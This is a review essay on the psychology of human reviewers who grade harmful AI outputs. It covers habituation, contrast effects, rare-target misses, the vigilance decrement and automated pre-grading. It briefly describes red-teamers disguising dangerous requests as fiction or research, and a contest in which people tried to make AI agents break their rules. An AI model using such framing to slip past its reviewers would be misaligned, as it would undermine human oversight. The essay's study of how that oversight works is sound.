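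Preis and colleagues suggest that the students may have decided early on how much the device hurt and then kept giving the same answer. If so, the stable ratings are less reassuring. A reviewer who has settled on a grade for "threats" can likewise keep giving it without examining what is unusual about the latest threat.

Students whose ratings fell more tended to show a larger decline in brain response in an area that included part of the right insula, with a correlation of 0.45. The researchers found this area by searching the whole brain for correlations, which tends to exaggerate their strength, but the result is a reason not to assume that ratings and brain responses always change independently.

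Ratings did change over a longer period. In *The dynamic features of long-term habituation of negative emotions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 50 male students looked at the same 80 negative images every day for a week. Half saw moderately negative images and half saw highly negative ones. Over the week, they rated the images as less unpleasant and less arousing, and their pupils became smaller, a sign of lower arousal. Their eyes also rested longer on each point they looked at, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a weaker tendency to avoid the images.

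The men's reactions did not all change together. In the moderate group, men whose unpleasantness ratings varied more over the week also varied more in their daily changes in cortisol, a stress hormone. The group that saw more intense images showed no such relationship. A red team that monitored only one measure, such as self-reported distress, could therefore miss changes in the others.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a working week of review, and it suggests that reviewers may grade harmful material more mildly after repeated exposure. But the men saw the same 80 images each day, with no new or neutral ones for comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recognising the images may account for part of the change. New images on the eighth day might have seemed as bad as the original ones did on the first.

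### Physicians looking at needles

The participants in the studies above were ordinary volunteers or patients, and the longest exposure was a week. Physicians have often spent years around people in pain. Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, compared 15 internal medicine physicians with 15 people of similar age and education who had no medical training. Both groups looked at pictures of mouths, hands and feet being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton bud.

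The researchers used EEG to measure two waves. The N110 appears over the front of the head about 110 milliseconds after a picture, and earlier work had linked it to automatically sharing another person's emotion. The P3 peaks around 360 to 400 milliseconds and seems to reflect a more considered evaluation. At random points in the recording, participants had to press a button to report whether the picture showed pain. Afterwards they looked at the pictures again and rated the pain on a ten-point scale.

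| Measure | Physicians | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| N110 difference between needle and cotton-bud pictures | None detected | Present |
| P3 difference between needle and cotton-bud pictures | None detected | Present |
| Reporting whether a picture showed pain | All correct | All correct |
| Average rating of pain intensity | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| Average rating of unpleasantness | 3.02 | 6.33 |
| Empathic concern, from a questionnaire | 20.86 | 21.33 |

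Decety and colleagues compared the groups directly and found a significant difference for both waves, so the result doesn't rest only on one group's response being significant and the other's not. The study detected no difference between the physicians' brain responses to needles and cotton buds, but with only 15 physicians it could have missed one.

For a red team, the contrast between the button presses and the ratings matters more than the brain waves. Physicians and controls could both tell a needle from a cotton bud every time, but the physicians rated the pain half as highly. If a grading scheme used this scale and required reviewers to escalate anything above 5, the average control would escalate the needle pictures and the average physician would not.

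We can't tell whether the physicians' ratings were wrong, because the study had no independent measure of how much the needles hurt. The top of the scale stood for extreme pain, so a rating of about 3 is arguably more sensible for a small needle than one of 6 or 7. The physicians may have underrated the pain because they were desensitized, or rated it more accurately because they had seen much worse.

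The two groups may also have arrived at their ratings differently. Controls with a larger N110 difference tended to rate the pain as more intense, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation among physicians was only 0.13. The controls may have relied on their immediate reaction and the physicians on what they knew about needles. If so, experienced people could grade without much feeling. This explanation is plausible, but the groups were too small to confirm it.

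Popular accounts often merge this 2010 study with a brain-imaging study that Cheng and colleagues published in 2007. The two are easy to confuse because Yawei Cheng worked on both and the 2010 study reused pictures from the earlier one. The 2007 study used fMRI, and its physicians practised acupuncture. When the controls watched needles going in, activity rose in the insula, the cingulate cortex and a part of the brainstem involved in pain. The researchers detected no such activity in the physicians, who showed more activity in areas associated with attention and self-control. The pain ratings of 3.28 and 6.56, and the timing of the brain responses, come only from the 2010 study.

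### From brain responses to graded outputs

Neither study of physicians followed anyone through their training, so the difference may have existed before the physicians treated any patients. People who can't bear needles may avoid medicine or leave it. The physicians and controls in the 2010 study had similar scores for empathy and sensitivity to pain, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but a general questionnaire might not identify people who are squeamish about needles. A red team that compared its veterans with its newcomers would have the same problem, since the people most distressed by the work are probably among the first to quit. It would need to test the same reviewers when they start and again later.

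If experience did cause the difference, habituation is only one possible mechanism. Decety and colleagues propose that physicians learn to regulate their emotions, which reduces their own distress and leaves more mental capacity for helping the patient. They used many different pictures to limit habituation during the experiment, but this could not rule out habituation over years of practice. They argue that the missing N110 difference shows regulation taking effect very early, although a response that had faded through long exposure might look the same.

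The distinction matters for rotation because, after enough time away from the material, a habituated reviewer should react more strongly, but a reviewer who has learned to control their reactions may keep that skill.

A brain recording also can't establish that someone has stopped caring. Britton and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which cells in the amygdala responded most to new stimuli and less to familiar ones, so a weaker response may mean only that the stimulus is no longer new. The late positive potential is just as ambiguous. When Mastria and colleagues asked students to look for vehicles, pictures of trains and cars produced about as large a response as pictures of mutilated bodies and violent attacks. The trains presumably didn't distress the students, who responded to them because of the instructions. An instruction to look for serious harms might likewise sustain a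 reviewer's response to them after the emotional shock has faded.

These experiments used pictures, faces or a live animal, which participants could recognize as unpleasant almost at once. A reviewer has to read and understand an output before reacting to it, which can take seconds or minutes. Someone who skims may therefore miss a harm before any emotional response can begin.

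## Experiments on how exposure changes judgments of severity

Psychologists have also tested whether people judge something to be less severe after seeing a lot of it. In the experiments closest to a reviewer's work, participants watch the faces of patients in pain, then decide whether other patients are in pain, or how much. Researchers can score an expression by how strongly the muscles involved in pain contract, so they can show two groups the same expressions and compare the answers. The score reflects what the face shows, which may differ from what the patient feels, but most research on severity has no such measure.

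### Deciding whether someone is in pain

Grégoire's 2016 doctoral thesis at Université Laval, *Corrélats comportementaux et neuronaux de l'exposition répétée à la douleur d'autrui*, describes two early experiments by the psychologist Kenneth Prkachin, one published with Mass and Mercer in 2004 and one with Rocha in 2010. Some participants first watched intense expressions of pain. Everyone then tried to detect pain in very short clips of moderate expressions. Those who had watched intense pain were less willing to say that a patient was in pain, but they were as good as the comparison group at telling pain from no pain.

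In signal detection terms, exposure raised the criterion (c) and left sensitivity unchanged. The shift was large in the 2010 experiment, at 1.07 standard deviations. That figure is the difference between the two groups relative to the ordinary variation between people, not a change of 1.07 in c.

Coll, Grégoire and colleagues (2016) found the same stricter criterion while recording participants' brain activity (*Repeated exposure to vicarious pain alters electrocortical processing of pain expressions*). After exposure to others' intense pain, a brain wave called the late positive potential was smaller in response to expressions of pain. The N170, an earlier wave associated with processing faces, did not change. Participants may therefore have seen the faces as clearly as before but found them less striking.

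If exposure affects red-teamers this way, clearer standards should help more than rest. However, these participants saw each face only briefly, while reviewers usually have time to think.

### Rating how much pain someone is in

Grégoire and colleagues removed most of the time pressure in *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation* (2016), which the thesis describes in detail. In each of 108 trials, a participant watched a 4.8-second clip. One group saw patients wincing during shoulder exercises, and the other saw the same patients exercising their healthy shoulder with a neutral expression. A few seconds later, both groups saw a photograph of a different patient for two seconds and rated that person's pain on a scale from "no pain" to "worst imaginable pain".

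The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, leaving 14 people in each. Those who had watched intense pain rated the painful expressions 46.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 59.1 in the other group (d = 1.10). The intense-pain group had seen less than nine minutes of intense pain in total, spread over a session of about 45 minutes.

The exposed group still rated strong expressions as more painful than weak ones, by about as much as the comparison group did, but their ratings of the strong expressions fell too. Reviewers may therefore not keep grading the worst outputs correctly just because those outputs still shock them. A reviewer could recognise that one output is worse than another and still grade both too low.

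A second experiment used actors' expressions for the exposure clips and added a group that watched fear. The final groups contained 17 people who saw pain, 16 who saw fear and 17 who saw neutral faces. As in the first experiment, the pain group gave lower ratings than the neutral group (d = 1.03). The fear group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

According to the published abstract, exposure to fear also biases pain ratings, but the lack of a difference between the fear and neutral groups "warrants caution". That caution deserves more weight than the claim, because with groups this small the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. It therefore doesn't settle whether exposure to one kind of distressing material lowers grades for another, which a team would need to know before rotating people between harm types. The researchers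 also excluded 10 of their 60 participants, nine of them for unusually high or low ratings, which can influence the result of a small study.

Grégoire obtained a third positive result with 30 new participants in a brain scanner. The 15 who watched intense pain gave an average rating of 31, and the 15 who watched neutral faces averaged 44. The exposed group also showed less activity in several regions, including the insula. But within the groups, activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex did not predict a person's ratings. Exposure may have lowered both the ratings and the brain activity without one causing the other, although 15 people per group is too few to rule out a connection.

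The differences were similar in size across three samples, which is reasonably good evidence that the effect is real. However, all three samples came from one laboratory, and every rating followed a few seconds after a clip of someone in severe pain. The researchers compared average ratings over the whole session, so it is unclear whether the gap between groups widened as exposure built up, as expected with habituation, or was there almost from the start.

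### People exposed for years

In the same thesis, Grégoire also compared 14 people living with a partner who had been in chronic pain for at least a year with 10 people whose partners were healthy. The patients' partners did not rate strangers' pain significantly lower than the comparison group did, and they saw more pain in their own partner's neutral face. They may have been right, since someone with chronic pain can be suffering without showing it.

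A study with groups of 14 and 10 people could detect only a very large effect. Still, Prkachin, Solomon and colleagues found something similar when people without professional experience rated the pain of patients with shoulder problems. Those with a family history of chronic pain gave higher ratings than those without one. Therapists gave lower ratings than people with no experience of pain problems. Personal concern for someone in pain may affect ratings as much as the amount of pain a person has seen. Reviewers have no personal bond with the people an output might harm, so the therapists are probably the better comparison.

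Research on clinicians suggests that any effect of experience is smaller than the difference between Decety's 15 physicians and their controls. Gleichgerrcht and Decety (2014), in *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, collected ratings from 1,199 physicians in South America. Those with above-average experience rated patients' pain lower, but only by 0.16 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen physician from the more experienced group would give a lower rating than one from the less experienced group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if experience made no difference. The more experienced physicians felt as much distress as the others when they watched the videos, so numbness probably doesn't explain even this small difference.

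In *Facial Expression Overrides Lumbopelvic Kinematics for Clinical Judgements about Low Back Pain*, Courbalay, Deroche and colleagues (2016) had 21 experienced chiropractors and 21 trainees rate an animated figure bending forward. They detected no overall difference between the two groups' ratings, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, compared 90 medical students with 30 people who had no medical training. Students in their fifth and sixth years rated pain lower than those in their first and second years, but not significantly lower than the untrained group, because the newest students rated it higher than that group did. A second experiment, with 26 senior students and 26 untrained people,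 again detected no difference in ratings.

New medical students may therefore start out unusually alert to pain, or eager to show concern, and later return to an ordinary level. Similarly, a red team that used new recruits as its standard could wrongly conclude that its veterans had become desensitized when the recruits were grading too harshly.

People exposed to violence through their work can also judge it more harshly than others do. In *Perceptual discrepancies in the experience and reporting of violence against children*, social workers rated written accounts of violence as more severe than the writers did. The researchers suggest that frequent violence in the writers' own lives had desensitized them. The social workers' training or their duty to protect children could also have raised their ratings. This comparison is useful because the raters read text, as red-teamers do, but it can't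 show how the social workers' judgments had changed since they started the job.

### Parents watching violent and sexual scenes

For *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), Dan Romer and colleagues showed a national sample of 1,000 American parents six short movie scenes in random order, some violent and some sexual, and asked the youngest age at which they would let someone see each film. The scenes came from films such as *Casino Royale*, *Taken 2* and *The Terminator*, according to the press release *Parents become less sensitive to movie violence* (2014).

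At first, parents typically set the minimum age at about 17. By the sixth scene it had fallen to 13.9 for violence and 14 for sex, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), where Romer worked. Because the order was random, milder scenes at the end can't explain the change. Parents who had watched more films in the past week were also more permissive, but people who watch many films may already be more relaxed about them.

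This is a large change after a few minutes of viewing, but there is no correct answer to what age a film is suitable for. The parents may have become too permissive, or they may have been too strict about the first scene because they had nothing to compare it with. Every parent watched violent or sexual material, so the experiment couldn't show whether answers would have drifted downwards over six harmless scenes.

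Freedman, in *Does repeated media exposure desensitize parents to violence and sex?*, reports that parents' growing tolerance of violent scenes could extend to sexual ones, but that seeing sexual scenes first made no difference to how they responded to violent ones. If the same were true of reviewers, those rotated from violent to sexual outputs would carry their tolerance with them, while those rotated the other way might not.

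Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson (2018) ran a follow-up experiment, described in *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*. They randomly assigned 610 parents to watch four 90-second clips of either justified or unjustified gun violence, with the graphic consequences edited out. The parents did not become emotionally desensitized, but they were more willing to let children watch when the violence seemed justified. They still thought the films suited viewers older than 13.

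A mild grade doesn't show that the reviewer has become emotionally numb. Red-teamers often disguise a dangerous request as fiction or safety research, and the model's answer may repeat that excuse. Even a reviewer on their first day could grade such an answer leniently because it seems justified.

### Repeated wrongdoing and repeated claims

Familiarity can also make a particular wrongdoing seem less bad. Effron (2022) and Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) studied this "moral repetition effect". The effect depends on having encountered that specific wrongdoing before, because general leniency would soften judgments of new and repeated wrongdoings alike.

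The effect could matter more for red-teamers than for moderators. A red-teamer refining an attack may read 30 versions of the same dangerous answer before recording the one that works. By then the content is familiar, and the red-teamer might grade it as less severe than a colleague reading it for the first time would. The same could happen to a reviewer whose queue is full of near-duplicates from an automated tool.

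Repetition can also make false claims more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues tested whether this happens to professional moderators in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024). They recruited 199 moderators from the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. Several of the researchers also worked for TaskUs.

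The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

Repetition increased the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. Exposure therefore mainly moved their criterion, as in the experiments on detecting pain. They became more willing to call a headline true, with no detectable change in how well they could tell true headlines from false ones.

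Lin and colleagues then tested an "accuracy prompt" in samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, followed by another 239 moderators. Some participants were asked to rate how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting, when they first saw them. This eliminated the effect of repetition on belief in false headlines. In the Philippine sample, people even judged repeated false headlines to be slightly less accurate than new ones.

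The prompt might have worked by making people think critically before a claim became familiar, or they might have remembered their first answer and repeated it. The second explanation would be more worrying for reviewers, because someone who underrated an output the first time would keep underrating it.

Reviewers who grade each output as they first read it already do something like the accuracy prompt. The participants who rated interest are closer to a red-teamer in the middle of an attack, who reads each answer to see whether the model has started to comply. That red-teamer could grade the harm in the first successful answer before trying to improve on it. However, no participants in these experiments rated severity, so the results for the accuracy prompt are only a reason to test this idea.

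### Judging each output against recent ones

All the lower ratings so far could come from a change in what people compare against rather than a weaker response. Prkachin and his co-authors explained their detection results this way, saying that moderate pain looks like no pain beside the intense pain participants have just seen. For their own rating experiments, Grégoire and colleagues suggest that exposure may lead people to regulate their emotional responses more, or make later faces seem less threatening. Dirupo and colleagues describe a popular theory, also based on comparison, that doctors rate pain lower because daily contact with severe cases has changed their idea of extreme pain.

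The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory makes this idea precise. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme items in mind, and partly by how many of those items it exceeds. If S is the item's severity and the items in mind run from S_min to S_max, its range value is

R = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

If the item has rank r among N items, counting from the mildest, its frequency value is

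F = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

The judgment is a weighted average of the two:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

Suppose a reviewer weights the two parts equally (w = 0.5) and converts J into a grade from 1 to 5 by rounding 1 + 4J. The output being graded has a true severity of 50 out of 100.

In a mild batch, the other ten outputs have severities of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 65. The output is three-quarters of the way up the range (R = 0.75) and exceeds nine of the other ten (F = 0.9). This gives J = 0.825 and a grade of 4.

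In an extreme batch, the other outputs have severities of 30, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 94, 97 and 100. Now R is 0.29 and F is 0.1, so J is 0.19 and the same output gets a grade of 2.

The table adds an output with a severity of 90. The fixed-scale column shows the grades from a reviewer who places each output on the full scale from 0 to 100 and ignores the rest of the batch.

| True severity | Fixed scale | With the mild batch | With the extreme batch |
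|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If escalation requires a grade of 5, the reviewer working through the extreme batch misses a serious harm, even though they fully understand it and may be as upset by it as ever.

Habituation and range-frequency theory lead to different predictions. Habituation can explain why a reviewer gives an output a lower severity grade, but not why a reviewer who has just seen a mild batch would grade it higher than a fresh reviewer would. Rest should reverse at least some habituation, but under range-frequency theory, a reviewer who still has the same extreme examples in mind after a break will keep comparing new outputs with them. A few mild outputs, or reference examples covering the whole scale, might correct the reviewer's grading within minutes.

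The available experiments lean towards comparison, the idea that the mixture of items affects ratings more than the amount of exposure does. Preis and colleagues' students, who saw painful and harmless photographs mixed together throughout, barely changed their ratings over 45 minutes. In Grégoire's study, the ratings of participants who saw clips of intense pain differed by 12 or 13 points from those of a comparison group who saw none. But the two studies also differed in their pictures and in how they measured change, so they don't establish that comparison is the explanation.

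Grégoire accepts that participants may have changed how they used the rating scale. If watching patients in agony makes a person's idea of the "worst imaginable pain" more extreme, they could see as much pain in a face as before and give it a lower number. A red team would care about this even if nobody's perceptions had changed, because other people act on the grade.

Grades that depend on the batch can also make a reviewer seem worse at recognising serious harm. Suppose a reviewer grades batches of equal size and composition, alternately after extreme and mild material. Their d-prime is 2 within each batch, but their criterion is 1 after extreme material and −1 after mild material. Pooling the results gives a hit rate of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 26% and a d-prime of only about 1.3. Before concluding that a reviewer can no longer recognise serious harm, a team should check what the reviewer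 had been reading before grading.

### When serious harms become rarer

A second alternative to habituation is that reviewers' judgments shift with how often serious outputs appear. In 2018, Levari and colleagues used the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for people's tendency to define a category more broadly when its members become rarer. A reviewer who used to see several bomb recipes a day might start rating vague remarks about explosives as serious after the recipes disappear.

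This could mislead a company about its progress. If a safer model produced half as many serious outputs but reviewers began to count some moderate ones as serious, the recorded number would fall by less than half. Conversely, a model with many serious faults could lead reviewers to reserve the top grade for the worst.

Concept change is hard to distinguish from the other explanations. When serious outputs become rarer, a moderate output ranks higher among recent ones, so range-frequency theory also predicts a higher grade. Habituated reviewers might also recover some of their reactions once the queue became milder. The best evidence against simple recovery would be that reviewers graded moderate outputs more harshly than they had on their first day.

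Reviewers who adopt a broader definition of serious harm may not find more of it, because people can overlook rare targets when searching for them. A reviewer might escalate too many of the borderline outputs they notice and still miss a dangerous sentence buried in a long answer.

### Detection, grading and duration

Only the experiments by Prkachin and by Coll and colleagues asked people to detect something, and there exposure changed people's willingness to report pain. Grégoire's ratings, the parents' age limits and the moral repetition effect all concern grading. The moderators judged whether headlines were true, which is relevant to grading misinformation but is weak evidence of how they would grade a threat or a recipe for poison.

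| Experiment | Judgment | Time between exposure and judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coll and colleagues | Whether someone is in pain | Same session |
| Grégoire and colleagues | How much pain someone is in | Seconds |
| Romer and colleagues, 2014 | Suitable age for a film | Same viewing session |
| Lin and colleagues | Whether a headline is true | An intervening task |

None of the four studies in the table tested whether the effect lasted until the next day. The men in the previous section who rated the same 80 images every day gave milder ratings as the week went on, but this may be because the pictures had become familiar. The comparisons of clinicians cover years of exposure, but they can't separate its effects from those of training, age or who stays in the profession.

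Based on these experiments, red teams have more reason to worry about the last few outputs a reviewer read than about the reviewer's years on the job. If those recent outputs cause most of the change in judgment, moving reviewers to another team every few months would do little to keep their grading consistent during an extreme batch. Mixing mild and serious outputs in the queue and keeping reference examples in view would address that cause more directly, as long as the extra mild outputs didn't make serious ones too rare for reviewers to stay alert.

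## Experiments on missing rare targets in long reviews

A reviewer who is still as shocked by harmful outputs as on their first day can miss a serious one. People overlook targets with no emotional meaning, such as a letter T among Ls, when the target is rare or the search is long.

### The low-prevalence effect

In the standard experiment, people look through a long series of pictures and say whether each one contains a target. Researchers vary only how often targets appear. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the prevalence from 50% to 1% in 2005, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, threats in baggage and cancers in mammograms.

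Detection seems to get much worse when targets are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used results from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may also have missed the rarest items because they had less practice recognising them. Detection depended on how often each item appeared, so a reviewer who sees harassment every day might still overlook instructions for growing a pathogen.

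Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The radiologists in the session presumably knew it was a test, which could also have made them more careful.

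Not every study finds this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Red-teamers may likewise be no more likely to miss obvious serious harms when those harms are rare.

Nearly all of this work used images. One exception is a simulated clerical job in which people handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Handling emails is closer to reviewing AI outputs than searching images is, but emails are short. A 2,000-word transcript takes eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who has to get through 60 an hour can read only an eighth of each. Giving up early might therefore cause more misses in text than in images, though nobody seems to have measured this.

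### A stricter bar and an earlier exit

The leading explanation for these misses is that when targets are rare, people set a stricter criterion for calling something a target and give up searching sooner.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, and the true difference could easily be zero. The changes in criterion tended to be bigger in smaller studies, so 1.80 is probably too high. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the qualifying comparisons because they lacked the data. I still think the direction of the shift is well established. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

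Eye movements provide some evidence of early quitting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each picture as targets became rarer, and answered sooner that there was no target. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses came from hasty responses, which people corrected when they could. An undo button in the review software might therefore let reviewers correct some of their misses, but not harms in paragraphs they never read.

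However, quitting isn't the whole explanation. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* found that a change in when people gave up did not explain the effect in searches of moving displays.

In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more when people got feedback after every picture on whether they had been right. Someone who keeps hearing that "no target" was correct learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "no" may start to doubt their idea of the target and broaden it, which would produce the prevalence-induced concept change that Levari and colleagues described.

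*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested both possibilities with images of blood cells, some of them cancerous. With feedback, novices and experts both became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Reviewers probably seldom learn whether a grade of "not serious" was right, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity affects them. But radiologists in a screening service don't find out immediately either, and Evans's readers still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

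### The vigilance decrement

During and after the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why people watching for rare signals get worse at detecting them. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and observers had to report occasional double steps. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), detection had clearly declined after the first half-hour. Interrupting the task or telling people how they were doing could prevent the decline, but urging them to pay attention made no difference.

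The size of the decline depends on what researchers measure. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, in which sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71. This figure is scaled by the variability within each experiment, so it is not a fall of 0.71 in d-prime. An earlier review by Swets found that when d-prime fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. With a fall of that size, a reviewer who started with a d-prime of 2 and kept a neutral criterion would go from catching 84% of serious harms to 79%. Swets also found that a stricter criterion almost always accounted for part of the drop in detections, and often for all of it.

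The classic decline in detections over time may be weak in reviewers' work. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the existing research that detections don't decline when the signal remains in view. An output stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas the pointer's double step that Mackworth's observers watched for was over in a moment. Someone monitoring a live feed of chats is closer to those observers. A reviewer with a daily quota may be too, because they can't spend long on each output if they have another 400 to get through.

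The decline may also be larger when people have to rely on memory. In the 1995 analysis, the average decline in fast tasks with letters, digits or similar symbols was 0.47 when everything needed for the judgment was on display, and 0.76 when people had to compare each item with a remembered standard. The second figure comes from only five conditions, so this is weak evidence for keeping the severity scheme and reference examples in view.

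Psychologists have proposed many explanations for the decrement. According to resource theories, sustained attention uses up a limited mental capacity faster than people can replenish it. In mind-wandering theories, lapses occur when attention drifts from a dull task to a person's own thoughts.

A third explanation is that people start out expecting more targets than there are. As they learn how rare targets are, they say "yes" less often, until they report targets about as often as targets appear. Their stricter criterion would reflect learning rather than exhaustion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a related argument that changes in motivation and effort lead people to raise their criterion, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays the same.

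Habituation is another possible explanation. Jane Mackworth proposed that the brain responds less and less to a stream of repeated events, most of which are not targets. People could habituate in this way to a clock's ordinary ticks or to page after page of harmless text, without seeing anything distressing. A team that found a decline over each shift could therefore rule out only the kind of habituation that depends on exposure to harm.

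One of the few vigilance experiments with words illustrates Skinner and Giesbrecht's warning about tasks that produce very few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate describe how Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, most of the other words were ordinary objects, but some were animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to decline over time when the researchers counted every word, but when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, sensitivity held steady and the criterion became stricter. People almost never mistake an object for a four-legged animal, so false alarms to objects were already too rare to fall noticeably.

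Other researchers have disputed the broader claim that sensitivity rarely declines, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far. A later experiment that varied the strength of the signal found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses together. But when researchers applied the same method to data from a large earlier study, lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. To avoid confusing lapses with lost sensitivity, a red team should measure how well its reviewers distinguish serious outputs from moderately harmful ones, because nearly everyone can tell a bomb recipe from a harmless output.

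### A second harm in the same transcript

Radiologists have known for more than 50 years that finding one abnormality in an image can make them more likely to miss another (reviewed in Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*). The older name, "satisfaction of search", came from the theory that radiologists are satisfied once they find something and stop looking. But according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Berbaum and colleagues showed that stopping early did not explain the misses, and some researchers now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses". Other explanations are that the first find makes people look for more of the same, or that it takes up attention and memory they need for the rest of the search.

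Early stopping may contribute to misses after all. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people search cluttered natural scenes for semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and others hard. The researchers found evidence that people stopped searching too soon after finding a first face.

The size of the effect is less certain. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that the usual calculation is biased and can produce an effect where none exists. When they corrected for the bias in two of their own data sets, the modest effects they had originally found were no longer significant.

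In a long transcript, a model playing an extremist might open with a paragraph of ethnic insults, rated moderate under the team's scheme. Forty lines later, among advice about running a meeting, it might explain how to buy a restricted chemical without attracting attention, which is a serious harm. A reviewer might record "hate speech, moderate" and go to the next transcript, or read to the end but look mainly for more insults. Either way, they could miss the serious harm, and nobody would have much reason to check the transcript again because the record would show that a reviewer had read it and found a violation.

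*How did I miss that?* notes that in satisfaction of search, the missed abnormality is usually of the same type as the one already found, such as another fracture. A radiologist who misses a cancer while looking for pneumonia has made a different kind of error, which can happen even when nothing else has been found. The chemical in the transcript is a different type of harm from the insults, so a reviewer assigned to hate speech might miss it even without the opening paragraph. Asking reviewers for a separate answer on each type of harm, instead of one grade per transcript, might help with both problems.

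### Automated grading and two queues

Software now strongly affects how rare serious harms are in a reviewer's queue. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another and a "judge" model scores every conversation, then flags the most concerning ones for people. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A practitioner quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described checking outputs by "first using a machine, then using rules, and finally using human eyes".

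Automated systems can do part of the reviewing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Automated systems judged the attempts first, and human experts were available for appeals. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024) explores using language models to remove harmless comments from Google raters' queues and escalate harmful ones quickly.

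As a hypothetical example, suppose a red team generates 100,000 outputs, of which 100 (1 in 1,000) are serious harms. An automated grader forwards 450 outputs to reviewers, including 90 of the serious ones, so 1 in 5 of the outputs that people read is serious. The miss rates in the table, 30% for the raw queue and 12% for the filtered one, come from the mammography experiment.

| | Raw queue | After automated grading |
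|---|---|---|
| Outputs to read | 100,000 | 450 |
| Serious outputs among them | 100 | 90 |
| Reading time at 60 an hour | about 1,667 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Serious outputs per hour | 0.06 | 12 |
| Serious outputs caught | 70 | 79 |

With the grader, the team catches nine more serious outputs than it would by reading everything, in less than 1% of the time. The grader misses 10 of the 100 serious outputs, and the reviewers miss 11 of the 90 it forwards. At the same reviewer miss rates, the team would catch fewer than by reading everything if the grader forwarded fewer than about 80. Few teams could read everything, though, and a random sample of 450 outputs from the raw queue would contain a serious one less than half the time.

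The miss rates are guesses. Serious harms are rarer in the raw queue than cancers are in breast screening, so reviewers might miss more than 30%. The 12% comes from a session where half the cases were positive, so it may be too low for a queue where one in five cases is positive. Automated graders also probably forward obvious harms more reliably than subtle ones, which would make the reviewers look better than they are.

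Vigilance research also predicts more trouble detecting serious harms in the raw queue, where more than half of eight-hour shifts would contain none. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people searched rows of six disks for one that was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained one. Over time, people became less willing to report a larger disk, especially when these were rare, but their ability to distinguish them did not change.

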